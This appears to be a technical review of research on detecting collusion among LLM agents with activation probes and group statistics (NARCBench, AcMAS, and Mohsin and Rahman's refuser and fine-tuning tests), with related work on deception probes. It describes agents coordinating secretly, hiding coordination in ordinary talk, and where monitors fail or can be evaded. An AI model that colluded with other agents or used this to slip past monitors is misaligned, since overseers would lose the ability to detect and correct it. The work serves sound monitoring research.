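For each agent, the researchers record the activation vector at the last token of its public messages in five middle layers, such as layers 26 to 30 of 64 in Qwen3-32B, and average over these layers. In the committee task they also average over the three rounds of discussion, while in the unfamiliar tasks they use only the final round.

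They then train a linear probe to distinguish colluders from honest agents. The training data come only from the 36 retained collusion runs, which provide 72 agents of each kind. For the committee task, they train on 16 domains, test on the seventeenth, and repeat this for every domain. For the unfamiliar tasks, they train on all the committee data and make no further adjustments.

The probe gives a direction d, and each agent j gets the score

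sⱼ = zⱼ · d

where zⱼ is the agent's standardised activation vector. A group statistic S then combines the four agents' scores or vectors into one number for the whole run. The detector raises an alarm if S exceeds a threshold η, which the operator chooses so that control runs rarely exceed it.

With s₍₁₎ as the highest score and s₍₄₎ as the lowest, three of the five group statistics are

highest score = s₍₁₎

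split = (s₍₁₎ + s₍₂₎)/2 − (s₍₃₎ + s₍₄₎)/2

mean cosine similarity = (1/6) × Σ cos(zᵢ, zⱼ), summed over the six pairs of agents

Suppose the scores in a run are 2.1, 1.7, 0.3 and −0.1. The highest score is 2.1. The top two average 1.9 and the other two average 0.1, so the split is 1.8. The table compares this run with three others, all invented:

| Run | Scores | Highest score | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
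| Two agents collude | 2.1, 1.7, 0.3, −0.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| All four collude | 1.7, 1.6, 1.6, 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Nobody colludes | 0.6, 0.2, −0.1, −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Nobody colludes, but the task adds 1.5 to every score | 2.1, 1.7, 1.4, 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.6 |

The highest score detects collusion among all four agents, but it also raises a false alarm when a new task increases every agent's score. The split ignores increases shared by all the agents, so it avoids this false alarm but misses collusion among all four.

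Mean cosine similarity doesn't use the probe direction. Suppose four honest agents have a similarity of 0.9 in every pair. If two of them collude, and this only lowers their similarity to the two honest agents to 0.8, four of the six pairs change and the mean falls from 0.90 to 0.83. Giving two of the agents different private instructions could have the same effect without collusion.

The remaining two statistics require additional training on whole runs. The "asymmetry probe" is a classifier that uses the variance, range, split and mean of the four scores. "Sorted concatenation" orders the agents by score, joins their full activation vectors, reduces the result to 50 numbers and trains a classifier on those.

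### Why no statistic is known to be best

If an operator knew which agents might collude and exactly how collusion would change their scores, the best test would compare how probable the observed scores are with and without collusion. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other test would catch more cases at the same rate of false alarms.

In practice, the operator doesn't know which agents are colluding or how much collusion changes the scores. Four agents can form 11 different groups of two or more, eight can form 247, and twenty can form more than a million. A test that is best for one group and effect size is generally not best for another.

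One common compromise is to find the group and the size of effect that fit the scores best, and then compare that explanation with no collusion. Rose and colleagues show that two of their statistics follow from this approach under particular assumptions. The highest score is the right statistic if collusion raises exactly one agent's score. The split is right if exactly two of the four scores rise by the same unknown amount. If honest scores vary with standard deviation σ, the ratio of the two probabilities for the split is

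exp( split² / 2σ² )

With σ = 0.5, the first run in the table gives a ratio of about 650. The honest run with a split of 0.6 gives about 2. This is still above 1 because the test always uses the pair of agents that looks most suspicious, and the threshold has to allow for that.

Both derivations also assume that the agents' scores are independent and normally distributed. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that independence won't generally hold, and it is unlikely to hold for the scores of agents that read the same discussion.

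The best way to combine scores over time also depends on how often an agent colludes. Suppose a colluder's score is noisy, with a standard deviation of 1, and the operator has scores from 100 independent rounds. If the agent colludes in only one round, which raises that round's score by 6, the highest score will reveal it. The average will not, because it rises by only 0.06 and has a standard error of 0.1. If the agent colludes in every round and each score rises by 0.5, the average is five standard errors too high, while the highest score is only slightly above its usual value of about 2.5.

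HELIOS includes a way to accumulate evidence over several rounds. The operator turns each round's statistic into a p-value p, which is the chance of a value at least that extreme without collusion, and converts it into a multiplier:

F(p) = (1 − p + p ln p) / (p (ln p)²)

The evidence starts at 1, and each round multiplies it by F(p). A p-value of 0.05 multiplies it by 1.78, and an unremarkable 0.5 by 0.64. The detector raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 100, for example after eight consecutive rounds with a p-value of 0.05. The chance of a false alarm in an honest run is then at most 1%, however long the run lasts.

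This guarantee requires each p-value to be valid given the earlier rounds, which is difficult to achieve in a conversation. An honest agent with an unusual personality may score high in every round for the same harmless reason, and the method would count each round as new evidence. Rose and colleagues propose this approach but leave large-scale testing to future work.

### Results when agents are told to collude

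On the committee task, every model reached an AUROC of 1.00 with at least four of the five statistics. Mean cosine similarity had AUROCs between 0.91 and 1.00. The unfamiliar tasks were a much better test. In each cell below, the first figure is the average AUROC over the six kinds of work, and the second is the AUROC for coordination hidden in ordinary talk.

| Statistic | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1 32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
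|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.84 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.98 | 0.56 / 0.74 |
| Split | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.92 / 0.99 | 0.69 / 0.87 | 0.65 / 0.40 |
| Mean cosine similarity | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.99 |
| Asymmetry probe | 0.87 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.99 | 0.64 / 0.65 |
| Sorted concatenation | 0.82 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.75 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 0.77 |

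The best statistic for each model scored 0.99 or 1.00 on hidden coordination, but nobody would know in advance which statistic to use. For GPT-OSS-20B, mean cosine similarity detected hidden coordination almost perfectly, while the split did worse than guessing. That model also refused or failed to collude so often that the researchers could test it on only three of the six kinds of work.

The high AUROCs on the six kinds of work look less useful at a strict threshold. With Llama-3.1-70B, the model with the best results overall, the split caught the most collusion at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but still only 38% of it. This figure is uncertain because the six kinds of work have only 36 control runs. A single false alarm is a rate of 2.8%, so a measured rate of 1% or less requires a threshold that no control run exceeds. The true false-alarm rate at such a threshold could still be as high as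 about 8%, at 95% confidence.

Results for a single kind of work are even less certain. On the software-release task with Qwen3-32B, the AUROC of the highest score was 0.77 in the April version and 0.32 in the latest one. On code review, it rose from 0.69 to 1.00. Between versions, the researchers changed the probe settings and dropped more of the training runs. Each kind of work also has at most six collusion runs, and only four of the software-release runs passed the researchers' checks for Qwen. I would therefore not draw strong conclusions from which statistic did best on which task.

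The hidden-coordination results are more consistent, but they don't show that the detectors respond to successful coordination. Rose and colleagues measured how closely the receiving agent's choices followed the hidden information. The correlation averaged only 0.42 and was above 0.5 in 11 of the 20 sessions. Manual checks found that the colluders still attempted the scheme in the other nine. The best statistics nevertheless separated all 20 sessions from the controls, which suggests that they respond to the agents' roles or attempts at least as much as to the coordination itself.

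The researchers also asked language models to find the hidden coordination by reading the conversation:

| Judge | Colluding sessions flagged | Honest sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, general instructions | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, general instructions | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with a description of the threat | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with examples from the committee task | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
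| Claude Sonnet 5, with a description and similar examples | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The last row shows that a capable judge can detect collusion from the text if it knows what to look for. The activation statistics did better than a judge without that knowledge. But this comparison somewhat favours the statistics, because the activations come from agents with their private instructions in context, whereas the judge reads only the public conversation.

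Larger groups made detection harder. With eight Qwen agents, two of them colluding, the AUROC on the six kinds of work was 0.51 for the highest score and 0.58 for the split, compared with 0.84 and 0.88 with four agents. This may be partly because, with more honest agents, one of them is more likely to score high by accident. For independent scores with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of four averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of eight averages 1.42. Sorted concatenation did best, and its AUROC rose from 0.64 with two colluders to 0.74 with four. All five statistics still detected the hidden coordination almost perfectly.

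In another test, the researchers told the agents they were being evaluated. The agents still colluded, and the average AUROC on unfamiliar tasks fell moderately, from 0.89 to 0.82 for the split. This is weak evidence about agents that actively try to hide, because an agent that knows it is being evaluated may not know how to change its activations.

### Collusion that nobody instructed

A useful detector should also work when agents start colluding on their own. To test this, Rose and colleagues used an environment by Shi, Zhang and Yang in which two agents have to accept or reject each other's work. A software fault keeps their messages too short for either agent to check the other's work properly, but sometimes an agent accepts the work anyway.

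The researchers ran 48 conversations of ten rounds each. In 229 of the 480 rounds, they counted at least one agent as colluding. They then applied the detectors trained on Qwen's committee discussions to new conversations between Qwen agents.

| Statistic | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Sorted concatenation | 0.73 |
| Mean cosine similarity | 0.64 |
| Split | 0.51 |
| Asymmetry probe | 0.50 |
| Highest score | 0.49 |

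Three of the five statistics were at chance, and they were the three that depend entirely on scores along the probe direction, so it is doubtful that the direction represents collusion in general. The 0.73 for sorted concatenation is more encouraging, but its margin of error is larger than the reported ±0.006. Sampling error alone would be about 0.02 even if all 480 rounds were independent, and rounds from the same conversation are not.

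The failure may also be due as much to the labels as to the detectors. Claude Sonnet 5 found explicit reasoning about colluding in only 2 of the 229 cases. Rose and colleagues say it is unclear whether the agents colluded deliberately or just showed poor judgement. The HELIOS definition doesn't depend on intent, but the probe was trained on agents following a secret plan. An agent that carelessly approves unchecked work may have nothing similar in its activations. The labels also include rounds in which only one agent accepted the work, although HELIOS requires at least two agents to take the harmful action.

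A second experiment recreated part of the Hugging Face incident with GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers looked for agents that answered a request for help on a shared message board. In 1,152 runs of four agents each, only four agents posted a solution. The AUROCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, but with four positive cases the sampling error is roughly 0.14. The probe came from Qwen, whose vectors are longer than GPT-OSS-120B's, so the researchers cut off the extra dimensions. Since there is no reason for the remaining dimensions to have the same meaning in both models, this experiment provides almost no evidence either way.

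### Comparing each agent with normal agents

If nobody knows what uninstructed collusion looks like in activations, a detector could instead score how far each agent departs from a reference set of normal runs. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, do this with a system called AcMAS. They scale each activation vector h from normal runs to length 1 and average the results to get a prototype μ. An agent's distance from normal is then

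δ = 1 − (h / |h|) · μ

AcMAS flags the agent if δ is above a threshold, which is 0.12 by default. If μ has a length close to 1, the default threshold corresponds to an angle of about 28 degrees between the agent's vector and the prototype. The vector comes from the last layer, at the last token of the agent's response. When all agents act in synchronised rounds, AcMAS also updates the prototype after each round using the agents it has not flagged.

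The prototype requires no examples of misbehaviour, but the threshold does. Xu and colleagues chose it using labelled examples of normal and compromised agents.

AcMAS was tested on attacks against individual agents, not on collusion. The attacks put misleading information into an agent's input, memory or tool outputs. With GPT-OSS-20B, AcMAS had AUROCs between 0.976 and 0.995 across five datasets. It caught 92 to 95% of compromised agents and falsely flagged 4 to 7% of normal ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of compromised agents caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was between 0.92 and 0.95. G-Safeguard, a detector that analyses the network of messages between agents, averaged 0.71 when agents acted in rounds and 0.43 when they acted at different times.

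These results are strong, but a detector with a false-alarm rate of 5% per agent would flag about four agents at every step in a system of 80 honest agents. Differences in the agents' instructions may also have made the task easier. In the published example of a poisoned memory, the attacked agent's system prompt includes an instruction to convince the other agents of its answer, which the normal agent's prompt lacks.

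The more serious problem appears when the task changes. Xu and colleagues built a prototype from 100 normal runs on common-sense questions and applied it to two other datasets. They then added normal runs from the new dataset to the prototype:

| Normal runs added from the new dataset | Normal agents flagged, tool-attack dataset | Normal agents flagged, memory-attack dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
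| 100 | 100% | 19% |
| 200 | 16% | 7% |
| 300 | 7% | 6% |

AcMAS flagged every normal agent before the additions because its reference set contained only common-sense questions. Xu and colleagues suggest discarding the old prototype when the task changes and building a new one from 50 to 100 normal runs. This requires few runs, but someone has to notice the change and be sure that the new runs contain no collusion.

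AcMAS can also try to correct a flagged agent by moving its activations towards the prototype:

h′ = h + λ(μ − h)

The strength λ rises from 0 to 1 as the agent's distance from normal increases. Xu and colleagues report that the correction reduced the success rate of attacks from about 88% to 3%, while 98% of tasks still produced a final output. The formula as written seems unlikely to do this, because the prototype has a length of at most 1, while raw activation vectors are usually much longer. For a vector of length 100 and λ = 0.4, the result is 60% of the original vector plus a prototype term of length at most 0.4, so the vector's direction barely changes. The correction would make more sense if they first scaled the activations to length 1.

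AcMAS is also limited in detecting collusion because it judges each agent separately. It could flag colluders whose activations are individually unusual, but not a pair like the two agents that each hold one share of a secret bit. The highest score, the split and the asymmetry probe have much the same weakness because they start from a separate score for each agent.

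## What collusion detectors respond to

In the NARCBench tests, every colluder had received a private instruction to collude and no honest agent had. A detector could score perfectly just by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent followed it. The tests of AcMAS have the same problem, because the compromised agents had read harmful text that the normal agents had not. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tried to fix this by adding agents that receive the instruction but refuse to follow it.

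### Adding agents who refuse

The main task reuses the 50 committee scenarios from NARCBench, mostly with Qwen3-14B. Three to eight agents discuss two options in public for four rounds and then vote. The evidence supports one option, and colluders push for the other, called the target. Starting in one of the first three rounds, some agents have extra text in their system prompts. If at least two agents have this text, they can also message each other privately before each public round. Before the text is added, their contexts are the same as an honest agent's.

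| Agents with extra text | What the text contains | Runs | Runs in which all of them voted for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders | A motive, and an instruction to push the target without anyone noticing | 1,000 | 41% |
| Refusers | The same, plus a note that they have decided not to take part | 300 | 4% |
| Free choosers | The same as colluders, plus a statement that the decision is theirs | 900 | |
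| Honest coordinators | An instruction to compare notes privately and make sure the group examines the evidence | 600 | 2% |

Other runs include ordinary committees with no extra text, agents who openly prefer the target, and lone deceivers who have the colluders' instruction but no partner. The paper reports 2,500 episodes for the committee task, but its breakdown adds up to 4,300. The smaller figure apparently leaves out the ordinary committees and the agents who openly prefer the target. A second task has 1,476 episodes in which a board decides whether to approve a code change with a hidden flaw.

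Each instruction has five wordings, and the researchers tested each probe only on scenarios and wordings that were not in its training data. They added most of the comparison groups after an early version of the benchmark proved too easy. In that version, a probe reached an AUROC of 1.00 but scored failed attempts as high as successful ones. It also flagged every supposed colluder that had no one to collude with.

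### What each comparison can show

A frozen model's activations depend only on its context, so the meaning of a high AUROC depends on how the contexts of the two groups differ. Mohsin and Rahman list the differences for each comparison:

| Groups compared | What differs | What a high AUROC could reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and honest agents | Instruction, goal and decision | Any of the three |
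| Colluders and refusers | Refusal note, goal and decision | Any of the three |
| Colluders and refusers, after deleting the instruction and private messages | Only what the agents wrote | Traces of the goal or decision in that text |
| Colluders who acted on the instruction and colluders who didn't | Decision | Decision |
| Free choosers who joined and free choosers who refused | Decision | Decision |
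| Agents with a goal trained into their weights and agents without it | Weights, goal and decision | The goal, the decision or another trace of the training text |
| Any runs scored after the vote | Outcome | Outcome |

The agents' own messages also differ in every row, because they depend on everything else. This matters most for the agents that chose freely whether to join. An agent's private "I'll go along with this" stays in its context, so a probe could separate joiners from refusers by detecting that sentence. The researchers also did not assign the decisions at random, and some scenarios may make joining more likely.

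### How the vote reveals the answer

A run counts as successful collusion if every colluder votes for the target. A rule that flags any run with a vote for the target reaches an AUROC of 0.990 without using activations, but it detects nothing before the vote. Language models that read the public conversation and judged whether agents were colluding scored 0.97 when they could see the vote and 0.67 when they could not.

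The size of this problem depends on the task. In code review, where honest boards also approve some changes, the rule's AUROC was still 0.98, but it caught only 15% of collusion at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Mohsin and Rahman say that NARCBench scored its committee task after the vote. The latest paper by Rose and colleagues is unclear about this, because they describe recording activations during the three rounds of discussion in one part and at the final vote in another. Either way, they kept only the collusion runs in which both colluders voted for the target, so which runs counted depended partly on the outcome. The results that follow come from before the vote and include failed attempts.

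### Instruction or decision

Mohsin and Rahman first trained a probe with the NARCBench recipe, using only colluders and honest agents. Its AUROC was 0.46 for separating colluders from refusers, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.60 for separating colluders from honest coordinators. It caught 6% of collusion attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The code for AcMAS was not available, so they wrote their own version of its detection step. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers, 76% of honest coordinators and 19% of ordinary agents. The 19% is well above the 4 to 7% in the AcMAS paper, so this version may be weaker than the original, or the task may be harder. The original could still flag many agents that don't collude, because it measures how far an agent is from normal agents, and an agent that has just read and rejected a proposal to collude is not in a normal state.

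The negative examples for their best probe included refusers, honest coordinators and other lookalikes. The probe caught 86% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and separated colluders from refusers perfectly. But a refuser's prompt contains a note that a colluder's doesn't, so the probe could be detecting the note. To test this, the researchers deleted the instruction, the note and the private messages from the transcripts and replayed the rest.

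| Model and task | AUROC with full context | AUROC after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, committee | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-14B, code review | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-32B, committee | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, committee | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The probe's performance fell most in the main experiment, where it kept 22% of its advantage over the chance level of 0.5, compared with 49 to 59% in the other three settings. The claim that the probe mostly detects the instruction therefore fits the main experiment better than the replications. Only code review met the researchers' preregistered criterion for a full replication.

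The test removes the private messages as well as the instruction. Agents agree or refuse to collude in those messages, so deleting them would lower the score of even a probe that tracked the decision and ignored the instruction. Deleting only the instruction and the note would better show which of the two the probe tracks. The shortened contexts also differ from those in the probe's training data, which could lower its accuracy for reasons unrelated to collusion.

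The remaining tests avoid these problems because they leave the context intact. In some runs, colluders received the instruction but made no private agreement and didn't vote for the target. The probe flagged 59% of these runs, compared with 90% of runs in which colluders acted and 5% of runs with refusers. Among agents free to choose whether to join, it separated joiners from refusers with an AUROC of 0.86. On average, refusers scored 2.2 standard deviations above a normal agent, and joiners scored 4.9 above. The score rises when an agent goes along with the scheme, but the instruction alone also raises it considerably.

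A much simpler method does almost as well at separating colluders from ordinary agents, the comparison that earlier studies relied on. A classifier given only the length of an agent's messages, how many it had sent, when it spoke and the size of the group achieved an AUROC of 0.883. At separating colluders from refusers, it scored 0.542. The activation probes may not use these clues, but an AUROC of 0.9 against ordinary agents does not show that they detect anything more sophisticated.

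### How the NARCBench paper answers this objection

Rose and colleagues don't cite Mohsin and Rahman, but they do consider whether a probe might respond to differences between prompts. They argue that, because all four agents read the same prompt before the final vote, any signal at that point must come from how an agent represents its role. As a check, they trained a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed. They acknowledge that they can't verify their assumption directly.

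This defence is weak against the objection about instructions, because the colluders still have the instruction in their contexts. The check with honest agents doesn't answer the objection either, because neither half had the instruction.

The 14 collusion runs they discarded might have helped more. They mention that an agent might ignore the instruction on moral grounds, so at least some of the discarded agents probably refused without any added note in their prompts. Scoring those runs would have been an easy way to test whether the instruction alone is enough to trigger the probe.

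Their view that the probe detects an agent's understanding of its role may still be partly right. Operators might well want an alarm when an agent has accepted a secret role, even if it hasn't acted yet. But a probe that scores refusers as high as colluders can't distinguish accepting the role from being told about it.

### How much the public conversation contains

Activation probes often outperform monitors that read the conversation, either because the monitors miss evidence of collusion in the text or because the text could contain little of it. To estimate how much evidence the text contained, Mohsin and Rahman had a language model label which option each message supported. Its labels matched the majority view of three people on 97% of 60 messages.

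In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote, and most of these attempts failed. By the paper's figures, attempts without public argument made up 19% of the successful attempts and about 84% of the failed ones.

The researchers then trained a classifier on every agent's public position in every round. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 5% of all collusion attempts and none of those in which the colluders never argued for the target. The best activation probe caught 86% of all attempts and 77% of that subset. Much of the probe's lead comes from the instruction, which is in the agents' contexts but not in the public conversation.

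Detectors that read the public record can catch more than the 5% that the researchers treat as an upper limit. Two of the researchers' own classifiers, which used the words of the messages, caught 18% and 20%, and a language-model judge caught 25%. Wording and tone evidently contain some information that a list of positions leaves out.

Their definition of an attempt also favours detectors that respond to instructions rather than decisions. It counts every run with the instruction to collude as an attempt, although their audit found that agents hadn't acted on the instruction in 15.4% of these runs. A detector of instructions is credited for flagging those runs, but a perfect detector of decisions wouldn't flag them and so could catch at most about 85% of attempts.

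### What remains without the instruction

Mohsin and Rahman trained another probe only on free choosers to look for the decision itself. The positive examples were 674 agents who had agreed in private and voted for the target, and the negative examples were 560 who had refused. All of them had the same instruction, so the probe couldn't tell the two groups apart by whether the instruction was present.

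| Comparison | AUROC of the best earlier probe | AUROC of the decision probe |
|---|---|---|
| Free choosers who joined and who refused | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Colluders and refusers, full context | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, after the deletion | 0.61 | 0.73 |

The 0.73 shows that colluders and refusers leave different traces in the public conversation and that the probe can detect them. The paper takes it as evidence that the decision is present in the activations, but this evidence is weaker than it seems. After the deletion, the model processes only text that the monitor can also see, so its activations can't contain anything about the decision that this text doesn't carry. The result therefore doesn't show that the original activations held a decision hidden from a reader. A classifier trained on the words of the same messages would show whether activations add anything, but the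 paper reports no such comparison for colluders and refusers.

The decision probe is also a poor monitor. The plain version caught 19% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Adding negative examples from runs without the colluding instruction, including free choosers given an honest instruction, raised this to 45%. The 0.73 and the 45% therefore come from different versions of the probe, and the researchers describe the improved versions as exploratory. Honest coordinators caused the worst false alarms, so the probe may partly detect private agreement of any kind. More data hardly helped; in one test, increasing the joiners from 160 to 674 raised recall from 10% to only 14%.

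### A goal in the weights

A different test removes the instruction without deleting anything from a transcript. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned one copy of the model on replies from colluders who had acted, with the instruction left out, and another on replies from honest coordinators. Both copies then took part in ten unfamiliar scenarios with the same honest prompt. In a pilot, the copy trained on colluders' replies voted for the target 96% of the time, and the other never did.

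The best earlier probe, trained only on agents that had received instructions, separated the two copies with an AUROC of 0.995. Some of this separation could come from text in which the agents openly pursue the goal, so the researchers repeated the scoring using only messages sent before any colluder had argued for the target, in public or in private. The AUROC was still 0.970, although only 133 messages from the first copy met this condition. On the same messages, the decision probe reached 0.668, with a margin of error that includes chance.

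Unlike in the deletion test, the activations here can contain more than the text does, because the two copies have different weights. This is the strongest evidence that the probe detects more than an instruction. But the difference in weights may also reflect other features of the colluders' replies, such as a more assertive tone, and the honest copy doesn't control for those. Replaying the same messages through both copies would show how much of the separation remains when the text is identical.

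### Erasing the direction

To test whether agents use the direction the probe found, Mohsin and Rahman erased it from colluders' activations while the colluders were writing. The share of successful attempts fell from 41% to 26%, but was 43% when a random direction was erased instead.

This suggests that the direction contributes to collusion, but erasing a random direction is a weak control. Erasing the real direction probably changed the activations much more than erasing a random one, and may have lowered the success rate partly by disrupting the agents.

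Adding the direction to refusers did not make them collude, even at strengths that garbled their text. If the direction represented the decision to collude, adding it should have led at least some of them to collude. The researchers suggest that it instead represents an active collusive goal that the agent has not refused, though they have not tested this interpretation directly. It fits the results for fine-tuned agents and for colluders that triggered the alarm without acting.

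### Behaviour that nobody requested

The probe did not detect collusion that arose without an instruction. Mohsin and Rahman applied it, without retraining, to conversations published by Shi, Zhang and Yang, in which agents sometimes approve each other's work improperly. Its AUROC was 0.50, equivalent to chance. A classifier based on word counts reached 0.89, because these agents discussed the collusion openly.

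Rose and colleagues had mixed results in the same environment, though with different models and conversations. Together, the two studies provide at best weak evidence that a probe trained on agents instructed to collude can detect uninstructed collusion.

Studies of deception by a single model have run into the same problem. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on Gemma 3 models instructed to answer questions either honestly or falsely. In 29 to 41% of the examples where a model was told to answer falsely, it gave the correct answer anyway. These examples are much like refusers, but the probes flagged them about as reliably as actual lies. For the 27B model, the AUROC was 1.000 on examples where it lied and 0.998 on those where it didn't. For the 4B model, the figures were 0.998 and 0.999.

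Kumar notes that the probes could be detecting either the prompt or an intention to deceive. The results on other kinds of deception make it less likely that they detect a general representation of that intention. The 27B probe had an AUROC of 0.147 on cases where the model contradicted its own beliefs, so it usually ranked the honest examples as more deceptive.

The results for Llama-3.1-70B are more encouraging. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared explicit instructions to deceive with scenarios that only gave the model a reason to deceive. A probe trained on instructed deception reached an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous deception, and one trained on spontaneous deception reached 0.999 on instructed deception. The directions for the two kinds of deception had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated directions, so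 they seem to be related.

Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception may leave subtler traces, so a probe trained on it has to learn something more general. The noisier labels may also have helped by making it harder for the probe to rely on details of one setting. Either explanation would favour training on agents that made their own choices, as Mohsin and Rahman did.

The transfer has limits, though. A probe trained to distinguish honesty, fabrication and omission in instructed examples detected only 16% of spontaneous fabrications. A probe trained on spontaneous deception did little better than chance (AUROC 0.604) when it used activations from the end of the prompt. The successful probes used activations from the answer, so they may detect deception as the model writes it rather than an earlier decision to deceive. The study covers one model, and another language model labelled the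 spontaneous examples.

There is a similar result for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model reads. According to Mohsin and Rahman, Kale and Vishwanath found in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) that probes for such attacks mainly detect that an injection is present. The position and length of messages were enough to pass the usual test.

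### Using the best probe as a monitor

The number of colluders is normally unknown, so Mohsin and Rahman adapted a method for finding an unusual group among many. For each possible group C, the method computes

S(C) = (average score in C − average score outside C) / √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of agents inside and outside the group. The group with the highest S is the suspect group. For any given size, this group always consists of the highest scorers, so the method has to check only one group per size. With the earlier invented scores of 2.1, 1.7, 0.3 and −0.1, S is 1.27 for the top agent alone, 1.80 for the top two and 1.27 for the top three. The method therefore names the top two.

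Using scores from the best probe, the monitor named almost exactly the right agents before the vote. A live alarm based on the highest score caught 93% of attempts during the discussion, usually in the same round the instruction arrived. Both results are strong evidence that the monitor can identify who received the instruction, but much weaker evidence that it can identify who decided to collude.

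The alarm threshold also needs to be set carefully. On unfamiliar wordings, honest agents with extra instructions scored higher than expected, and the false-alarm rate exceeded its target. Setting the threshold on a wording that the probe hadn't trained on brought the rate to 1.0%, against a target of 1%. The rate was 2.5% when a threshold set on committees was used for code review and 4.0% in the reverse direction, although the AUROC stayed above 0.96 both times. Rose and colleagues also cite work by Das and colleagues (2026) in which colluders knew about the monitoring. Probes still ranked these colluders well but could catch far fewer of them at a fixed threshold.

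Mohsin and Rahman turn their tests into a checklist for other detectors, and some items take much more work than others. Scoring before the outcome and trying a classifier on message lengths require only existing transcripts. Deleting the instruction requires another replay, and testing refusers and free choosers requires new conversations. Training a goal into the weights takes the most work. The checklist also includes reporting recall at false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%, with enough honest runs to measure those rates. Even in their extended set of 3,894 honest runs, a 0.1% rate is only about four false alarms.

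In their benchmark, the monitor can read activations but not system prompts or private messages. But anyone who can record a model's activations can usually also read its context and search it for the instruction. A probe could still help if the instruction is disguised or buried in a long document. It detected unfamiliar wordings much better than a word-count classifier that read the prompts, which caught only 49% of attempts. The probe would be most useful for a goal trained into the weights, because then there is no instruction to find. In that test, it flagged every run with the collusive copy, but at the usual threshold it also flagged 21% of runs with the honest copy and 28% of runs with the original model.
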